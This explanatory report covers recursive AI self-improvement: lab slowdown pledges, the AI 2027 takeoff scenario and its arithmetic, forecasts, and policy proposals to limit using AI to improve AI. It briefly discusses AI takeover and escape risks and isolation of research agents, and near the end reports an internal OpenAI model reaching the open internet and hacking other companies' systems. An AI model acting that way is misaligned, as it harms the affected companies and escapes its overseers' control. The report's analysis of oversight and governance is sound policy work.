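Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly credits recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains and faster releases, according to the Financial Times, as cited in 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026). DeepMind had earlier written that safety research could keep pace with advancing capabilities only if AI did the vast majority of the thinking. A developer may therefore want automated researchers for safety as well as speed.

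Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, saw no comparable movement to slow down in China in September. That matters to American companies deciding whether to hold back, but it does not show how much research Chinese developers have automated.

Research agents would be useful even without rivalry, so these goals do not prove that rivalry drives automation. Anthropic's withdrawal of a safety commitment is better evidence. Until February 2026, the company was committed to never training a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. When it dropped this commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. A company in the right-hand column of the table faces the same situation.

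### The conditions for slowing down

In June, Anthropic supported a pause, provided that several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) thought such an agreement was unlikely.

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the company's decision to slow down depend on evidence of safety rather than on what rivals did. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. OpenAI was prepared to hold back further scaling when necessary, but Pachocki did not announce an immediate slowdown.

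Six days later, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to outside evaluators straight away, but left limits on the rate of progress to agreements between companies and governments. Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He also accepted that the shift would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

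On 30 November Anthropic went further and unilaterally postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

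Anthropic's staff had Mythos-class models for 15 weeks before the public did. A 14-day wait, counted from the first day of internal use, would have removed two of those weeks, and a 90-day wait would have removed almost 13. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that even the 14-day wait stops a new model from immediately improving its successor and gives researchers time to study the new model.

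On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and have safeguards ready before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The limits would cap AI's capability but not how fast it grows, so companies could still automate research as fast as possible until they reached the cap.

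### Whether the statements cost anything

Sceptics think that such statements mainly help the companies that make them. Anthropic called for a conditional pause about a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump, had already accused the company of using safety to slow its rivals through regulation, which Anthropic denies. If every company stopped where it was, the leader would keep its lead. A company can also offer to stop without giving anything up if nobody expects the conditions to be met.

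In the game, though, holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage, so one that sincerely wants mutual restraint would make the same offer as one that is bluffing. Rivals can tell them apart only if a company takes an action that puts it at a disadvantage. Sacks made a similar point in September by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

Anthropic's November measures do have drawbacks for the company. The six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead if it held up the company's progress as a whole. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better prevent misuse, although this restricts customers and not its own researchers.

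These sacrifices are too small to rule out the cynical reading. The wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. If Anthropic kept the restrictions even after a rival overtook it, that would be stronger evidence against the cynical reading.

### Giving rivals access to internal models

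A proposal called internal model transparency would reduce what a company gains from automating its research. A company that used a new model internally would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies. A developer with the best coding model could no longer use it to pull ahead in other fields, because rivals could combine that model with data only they had. In the game, if access cut the gain from getting ahead from $30 billion to $10 billion, a company that automated alone would get $40 billion instead of $60 billion, which is less than the $50 billion it gets if both hold back. Companies might then spend their money elsewhere and leave others to pay for better research agents.

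AI companies currently guard the advantage their models give them in research. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools. Sharing access to internal models would let outsiders test systems that only the developer's staff can examine now, and would make it harder for one company to have sole access to the most powerful model.

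But the rule would leave the commercial motive in place. Suppose rivals' access eliminated the gain from getting ahead, but better agents brought in an extra $25 billion from customers. A company that automated alone would still get $55 billion, and if its rival automated too, it would do better by automating than by holding back.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. A company could offer rivals a weakened version, charge a prohibitive price or provide too little capacity. A purely American rule would not bind Chinese developers, and extending it to China would require each country to check that the other's companies were offering their real internal models.

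Sharing would probably speed up AI progress in the short run, because companies that had fallen behind could use the best model at once. In the two-laboratory example from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, if sharing meant that each gain at one laboratory led to 0.6 of a further gain at the other instead of 0.4, each gain would lead to a total of 1.3 further gains instead of 1.1. To stop the feedback from amplifying itself, the companies would then have to weaken it by almost a quarter by investing less in research agents. Unlike a limit on internal use, the sharing rule would not require them to do so.

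## Scenario forecasts of takeoff driven by automated researchers

A scenario forecast estimates when each stage of AI research automation will arrive and presents those estimates as a story with dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose internal models take over its research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027.

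### How internal use becomes a date

The scenario measures the effect of internal use on research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier includes delays such as waiting for experiments to finish, so it is much lower than the speedup in coding alone. It applies only to algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of normal progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

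| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Staff, then the public |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Staff and a few officials |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Staff |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Staff; the public gets a cheaper version in July |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Staff |

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 once rivals have caught up with its previous public model. It withholds Agent-2, partly because the model is dangerous and partly because the company would rather use it for research. For about six months of 2027, customers therefore have versions of Agent-1 while staff move on to Agent-3, a longer gap than the 15 weeks between internal use and release for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenBrain had promised to show new models to the British government's AI safety institute before deployment,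 but it counts only external release as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about the models it keeps internal.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI labour grows much faster than the pace of algorithmic progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at roughly 50 times human speed and together make a year of algorithmic progress every week. The main constraint is then computing power for experiments.

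In June, the agents use only 6 percent of OpenBrain's computing power, compared with 25 percent for experiments. A rule limiting agents to 10 percent would not have restricted the company. Takeoff is fast in this scenario because the models get better, so a regulator would have to limit which models do research as well as how much computing power they use.

### From coder to superintelligence

The dates after March 2027 draw on a separate calculation, which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with no AI help and no additional training compute. They then divide that time by the multiplier, which rises on the way to the next milestone.

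| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Code as well as the company's best coder, 30 times as fast and in many copies | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | |

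The first step takes people four years. It would take about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and two months at 25. If the multiplier climbs steadily from 5 to 25 as research advances, the step takes about five months. The same method gives three and a half months for the second step and two for the third, so the whole takeoff lasts about ten months. That is close to the forecast's median of about a year and to the nine months in the story.

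The inputs are mostly educated guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the first step takes no time. Their 80 percent interval for how long people would need to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their interval for the arrival of superintelligence starts in June 2027 and extends beyond 2100.

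### The scenario against events

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging the predictions individually rather than in groups gives 75 percent. The scenario predicted that the top score on a coding benchmark would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue.

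OpenBrain's lead was less realistic. In the story, its rivals are three to nine months behind, but the group judged that the leading American companies were at most two months apart. If a company with such a short lead kept a model like Agent-2 to itself for half a year, rivals would overtake its public products.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimated pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by August 2026. They thought the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been accurate, but found the chapter on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects and concentrates its chips, less accurate.

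After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and concluded that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. The size of that lead depends on how overall progress is converted into the scenario's multiplier. If algorithms normally supply half of progress, they must improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. OpenBrain passes that level around January 2027 in the scenario, so the lead would be only about two months. METR's range for the total acceleration also included a value that would put reality well behind the scenario.

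### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The *AI 2027* team never agreed on 2027 as the median date for an intelligence explosion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time of publication, and other members expected it later. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, the *AI Futures Model*, which put its median forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later than before. The *AI Futures Model* attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The forecast changed more because of better modelling than because of new evidence.

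The next revisions moved the forecasts earlier instead. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August the group added a way to estimate that date from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift had already been 4, as Anthropic's survey suggested, the same formula would give September 2027. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much one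 trusts staff's estimates of their own productivity.

The *Q3.5* update reports that by 10 November everyone who wrote it expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Among the full model's simulations that matched an acceleration of 1.7, the median date was February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the probability of such an acceleration by November below 4 percent. Either something unlikely had happened or the model was wrong, and the forecasters could not say with confidence which part of it needed fixing.

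They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only progress in automating AI research. Faster research at Anthropic is no reason for someone who expects AI to stall for lack of data from other fields to change that view.

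### Why the same facts support fast and slow forecasts

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe took place in July 2025 at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguish four ways automation might develop:

- **Explosion:** AI automates more and more of the work, and each gain helps to remove the remaining bottlenecks.
- **Fizzle:** AI automates more and more of the work, but the resulting discoveries are too small to keep the process going.
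- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation, so they hold the overall pace to a manageable level.
- **Expanding pie:** progress may be rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

All four are consistent with heavy use of coding agents today. A model's difficulty operating a mouse and keyboard may look like evidence of a deep limitation, or of poor software tools that a company will soon replace. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about the hardest tasks may appear only shortly before full automation.

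Forecasts disagree mainly about whether AI's research ability will outgrow the difficulty of further progress, and fast forecasts assume that it will. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the time people would need rises about fivefold from one step to the next, from 4 years to 19 to 95. The multiplier rises fivefold over the first step, tenfold over the second and eightfold over the third, so the later steps are shorter. If it rose fivefold each time, every step would take between four and five months. If it only doubled each time, the three steps would take about 7, 16 and 41 months, and superintelligence would arrive in 2032 instead of 2027.

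The AI Futures Project's later model focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once coding is fully automated and chips for experiments are the main constraint, better taste helps more than faster coding. The model produces its fastest takeoffs when taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, looked instead at trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they gave about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

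OpenBrain's multipliers add up to roughly nine years of algorithmic progress at the unassisted pace between March and the end of September 2027. Algorithms normally supply half of AI progress, so this equals about four and a half ordinary years of overall progress. If the multiplier stayed at 50 until the end of December, the total would pass ten ordinary years. The true figure would be lower because unassisted researchers would also find new ideas harder to come by. *AI 2027* therefore sits near or inside the part of Forethought's range that Forethought considered unlikely, although it thought a smaller explosion was more likely than not.

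Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear. He expects models to become central to research, but part of each gain to be lost before it can contribute to the next, because some research is hard to automate and each extra agent working in parallel adds less. In the calculation, this means the multiplier would rise no faster than the difficulty. Takeoff could still be fast. With a fivefold rise at each step, the milestones arrive at regular intervals, as linear progress would suggest, but superintelligence still comes little more than a year after the first superhuman coder. Lambert's argument supports a slow forecast only if friction is strong enough to make those intervals long.

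A second assumption, about whether an AI able to automate AI research could also do most other work, affects how soon the rest of the world would notice. Toner and colleagues report that some participants thought it obviously could. Others expected it to need large amounts of data from each new field, or to wait for physical experiments that it could not simulate. If the latter are right, AI research could be fully automated well before AI transformed medicine or manufacturing.

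### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Recent forecasts differ partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster | When made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 2026 | AI automates over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | 2026 | 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 of AI that can build its own successor without people |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |
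| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Mechanize | 27 November 2026 | 20 percent chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert; median of 2040 for full automation |

Clark's threshold requires AI to do every task, whereas METR's allows people to do up to 1 percent of them. Patel's forecast covers every field, which makes it a stronger claim than either. Patel based it largely on AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. Patel's and Erdil's later dates are ten years apart, but some of that gap could come from differing definitions, since "full automation" may require more than matching the best experts.

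In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to METR's assessment. The most alarming came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also noted many sceptics. Several of these forecasts changed in response to the same assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the forecasters had used separate data.

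Some of the forecasts also assume that no one will adopt the policies they might be used to justify. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* assumed no slowdown by governments or companies, and since August the group's forecasts have described what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. They estimate what would happen without a limit on internal use, and the same events are less likely in a world that might impose one.

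### *AI 2027* with internal use held fixed

A detailed scenario is a poor guide to probability. If a scenario depended on ten independent developments, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of all ten happening would be about 11 percent. But the detail lets readers check whether its parts are consistent, for example whether OpenBrain has enough chips for its agents, and see which dates move when they change one assumption.

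The table does this for internal use. It is an illustration based on the scenario's own numbers, and its dates are not forecasts. In one version, OpenBrain is allowed to keep using superhuman coders for research after March 2027 but not their successors, so the multiplier stays at 5. In the other, the limit starts in early 2026 and the multiplier stays at 1.5. In both, the company is free to train and sell any model.

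| Milestone | Original scenario | Multiplier held at 5 from March 2027 | Multiplier held at 1.5 from early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | Late 2031 | 2042 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2050 | 2106 |

The earlier limit delays the superhuman coder by only about two months. In the original scenario, the multiplier stays below 2 for nearly all of 2026, so OpenBrain loses little by freezing it at 1.5, and new chips supply much of the progress anyway. A government that judged the policy by its first year would therefore see almost no effect. The limit matters far more later, when the multiplier would otherwise have risen from 5 to 2,000.

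Several other events in the story would happen more or less on schedule. China would still steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027 if the limit began in March. OpenBrain could still sell a cheap version of Agent-3 that July, with the same disruption to the market for programmers, and it would still be building data centres.

The late dates in the table are too late because *Takeoff Forecast* holds training compute fixed after the first milestone, while OpenBrain would keep adding chips. If the new chips contributed as much progress each year as unassisted research does, the waits would be about a sixth shorter at a multiplier of 5 and 40 percent shorter at 1.5. The later waits could shrink further, because better algorithms get harder to find while each new chip adds as much computing power as the last.

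The length of the delay also depends on how hard each step is. If every step were at the fast end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's ranges, people alone would need about six years for all three. OpenBrain would then go from superhuman coder to superintelligence in roughly two months with no limit on the multiplier and 15 months with it held at 5. The limit would still slow this part of the takeoff more than sixfold, but it would add about a year instead of more than two decades.

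## Proposals to limit or ban the use of AI to improve AI

A rule limiting the use of AI to improve AI has to restrict something inspectors can check, such as which tasks companies give to AI, which models they use, how large their training runs are or how quickly their models improve. Most proposals restrict one or two of these, and several would restrict much more than internal use. The reworked version of *AI 2027* holds a company's research multiplier at 5, which no regulator could do because nobody can measure a multiplier precisely enough.

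### Bans on AI that improves AI

The simplest rule is a ban on AI systems improving other AI systems, as proposed in *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by members of the campaign group ControlAI. This is close to the policy supported by the claim that internal use drives takeoff speed, since companies could keep training and selling models as long as people did the research.

The effect of such a ban depends on what counts as improving AI. Companies routinely have one model grade another's answers during training, so a literal ban would rule out a standard step in making ordinary products. It would also cover the agents that write most of Anthropic's code. A narrower ban might cover only research that AI does with no human direction, but it would have prohibited nothing that Anthropic measured in August, because the company found no fully autonomous work.

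More than 50,000 people have endorsed a different ban in an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute introduced in October 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety, they want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Because this ban applies only to the outcome, a company could run as many research agents as it liked, provided that it stopped short of superintelligence. The faster those agents worked, the less warning the company would have before reaching that point.

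Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. The agreement would cap the number of calculations per training run, and governments would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for. Dangerous research includes work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. For example, a method for training powerful models on a few hidden chips would defeat a system that relies on finding chips. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

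The limit on the size of training runs and the limit on research would each be weak without the other. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run of the maximum permitted size would achieve as much after three years as one 27 times larger does today. A limit on research alone would let companies make progress by building bigger models. The draft agreement applies to dangerous research whether people or AI systems do it, so the case for it doesn't depend on the claim about internal use. The agreement would also stop frontier training, whereas the main attraction of that claim is that frontier training could continue.

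### A rule for the leading company only

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard suggested that the company with the top-ranked model not use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. This would restrict one company at a time. In the thread that Willison quotes, Howard added that this would avoid "a dangerous power imbalance".

The rule limits which model the leader may use but not how many agents it may run, so the leader could still run its second-best model on every research chip it owned. The rule also needs a ranking that includes unreleased models. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by keeping its best model in-house, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for the first six weeks. Internal use would then be unrestricted when it gave the company the largest advantage.

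Howard opposes slowing recursive self-improvement and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". He meant the suggestion as a challenge to companies that call for slower progress. He argued that if these companies are sincere and have the best model, they should make sure that their own organisation can't use it.

### Limits on how fast models may improve

Governments could also limit how much AI capabilities increase within a given period, an option that Chan and colleagues list. A company could then use as many research agents as it wanted but would have to spread the resulting improvements over more time.

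If a regulator allowed companies to gain one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the pace of Anthropic's public models between early 2025 and mid-2026, the scores would be too imprecise to enforce the limit month by month. If two models' scores each have an independent error of about 4.4 points, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, the difference between them is uncertain by about 6 points. A company improving at two points a month would take six months to exceed the limit by that much. The regulator would need more precise tests or a limit that applied over a year or longer.

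A speed limit would also restrict progress from sources other than AI labour. In the one-year comparison of chips and labour, a company that froze its research labour and tripled its compute gained 16 points. A limit of 12 points a year would slow that company even though it had not increased its internal use of AI. Such a limit therefore suits people who worry about rapid progress from any source much better than it suits people who want training to continue freely.

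### What *AI 2040: Plan A* would slow

The most detailed proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), combines a speed limit with control over chips and research. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but this one describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

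The two governments first bring AI chips under control. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so governments can order these companies to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres the size of small cities. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of them. These chips all go to licensed data centres that auditors from both countries can inspect. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks it could be ready in only one or two years.

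*Executive summary*, an unofficial summary of the plan by hardlyworking1, describes the next step as a worldwide pause on training new models while governments negotiate the rules for resuming. Governments would probably check that data centres only run existing models. In the scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029.

After the pause, Plan A separates data centres into inference centres, which run approved models for customers, and research centres, which handle experiments and training. AI agents that do AI research must also run in research centres, under the strictest of three levels of control. Companies can therefore still use AI for AI research, but they must publish their algorithms, code and experiments, or, as Daniel Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*, "everything but the model weights". Members of the public can rent chips in a research centre and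 get the same access to frontier development as a company's own researchers.

The weights stay secret because a covert project could use them to start an intelligence explosion. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months, according to a passage from the plan that hardlyworking1 quotes. Publishing algorithms would also help covert projects, but the plan's authors think it would reduce the incentive to race, because a company could not keep a discovery to itself.

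The two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries. Below the ceiling, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models. The governments also try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because they can monitor or shut down a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once it has spread.

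This preference for chips over algorithms would weaken the software feedback loop that makes internal use seem dangerous. The one-year comparison suggests that the preference alone would not slow progress much at first, so most of the ten-year delay would have to come from the ceiling and the pauses.

In the scenario, both countries stop making AI more capable in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the greatest human experts. They keep these systems in secure data centres, have people and other AI systems monitor them, and use them for alignment research. The governments allow more capable AI only once they are confident that they have fully aligned AI, around 2040. In the meantime, the economy would still roughly double every year, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

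The authors considered stopping AI progress altogether, an option they call Plan S. They fear that countries would eventually abandon such a deal and race again, perhaps in worse conditions. Alexander compares the deal with the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, which in his account barely lasted two years, and with the START nuclear arms treaties, which held for a few decades. Covert work also limits how long the plan can take. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country which hid 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion with them, so the plan has to finish its main work within about that time.

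To discourage either country from leaving the deal, each builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could take them.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for. In a comment included in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argues that verification and very strong transparency would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. Both would also help enforce a narrower limit on internal use, since inspectors who could see what every research chip was doing could distinguish running agents from training models.

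### Thresholds that redirect research

IFP proposes setting risk thresholds for automated research and encouraging companies that pass one to move resources elsewhere. This plan could start without a treaty. The companies could move the resources to products and applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. IFP counts work on the safety of models and on society's defences, such as protection against cyberattacks, as safety research.

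IFP does not propose specific thresholds and leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the kind of capability a company is developing. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, write guidelines on managing rapid improvement, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. CAISI could also place staff inside AI companies.

IFP wants to prevent jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos from happening every day, so paced research could still be much faster than today's. Most of its 23 recommendations concern information, verification and security. None would directly limit research at American companies now, because IFP looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless.

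Incentives work only if they outweigh what a company gains by using its chips for research agents rather than customers. Suppose a chip is worth $30,000 a year to the invented company when it runs research agents and $20,000 when it serves customers. A subsidy slightly above $10,000 a chip would persuade the company to move all 5,000 of its research inference chips to serving customers, at a cost of about $50 million a year. If better agents raised the value of a research chip to $100,000, the subsidy would cost about $400 million a year. A government that used subsidies rather than penalties would therefore have to pay most when AI research was accelerating fastest.

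Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, present a wider menu without choosing from it. Besides the limit on capability gains, they suggest that governments consider:

- making continued development or deployment conditional on safety measures, such as robust monitoring of automated research, or on consulting more of the people affected;
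- working with data centre operators on ways to pause specific research workloads;
- requiring some automated research systems to run only on isolated networks;
- preparing tools to verify any future agreement on pacing.

Pausing workloads would limit internal use most directly. An operator could stop a company's research agents while the same data centre kept serving customers, if it could tell the two workloads apart. Isolation is mainly a way to stop AI systems from escaping or leaking weights, but it could also slow research, as OpenAI found when it had to move its Astra workloads to more secure environments.

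### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. Willison counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Pachocki, Clark, Dario Amodei and Safe Superintelligence's Ilya Sutskever. They warn that AI may start to improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that industry, governments and society may need to buy time. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist.

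The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduces this request and the argument for it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI development but don't ask anyone to do so yet.

News organisations described the request differently. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a framework "capable of throttling AI development". Fortune (2026) emphasised that the tools would be used only if a slowdown became necessary, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text does not call for a stop or a pause.

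The letter does not define its central terms. IFP takes "pace" to mean limiting the speed of automated AI research, but points out that the request could cover many policies. A cap on research agents, a limit on training runs, a delay before internal use or the whole of Plan A would all fit it. "Automated AI development" is just as ambiguous. IFP uses "automated" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, including today's coding agents, and "fully automated" for research that AI systems run from start to finish. A rule based on the first meaning could apply immediately, but one based on the second might not apply for years.

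The letter also does not specify what evidence would justify slowing down or who would decide. This vagueness probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign. But a signature shows only that someone wants the option to slow down, and is weak evidence that they would support any particular limit on internal use.

### The thresholds that companies set themselves

Several companies have set their own thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies. The definitions vary between companies, and reaching a threshold usually obliges a company to improve its safeguards, which may not slow its research.

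| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation a plausible cause | The company must address the risk in its safety policy; its earlier promise not to train without adequate safeguards has lapsed |
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | AI as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
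| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | An AI researcher better than people, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates; at a higher level, AI that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

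Anthropic is close to its own threshold, but a company improving its models at twice the normal pace would have to become 2.5 times faster to reach the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's "Critical" definition. Two companies improving their models at the same pace could therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether they had reached a dangerous level of automation.

The speed measures also register an acceleration only after it has begun. OpenAI's requires several months of sustained progress at five times the 2024 rate, and six months at that pace would bring two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's definition reduces this problem by also counting a superhuman AI researcher, which the company could detect before the acceleration showed up in new models.

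Anthropic's 14-day wait is different because it restricts internal use directly, regardless of how good the company's safeguards are. But the wait is short and voluntary, and it does not limit how many agents Anthropic runs afterwards or its use of older models in the meantime.

### What the law requires of internal use

Existing laws mostly require companies to assess and report risks. None of the main laws on frontier AI caps how much AI research a company may give to its own models.

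California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use internally. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger. Those activities could include automated research.

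Neither law requires disclosures specifically about automated research. IFP adds that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. A regulator could therefore know that a company had a framework for internal use without knowing how many agents it ran, what they did or how often people checked their work.

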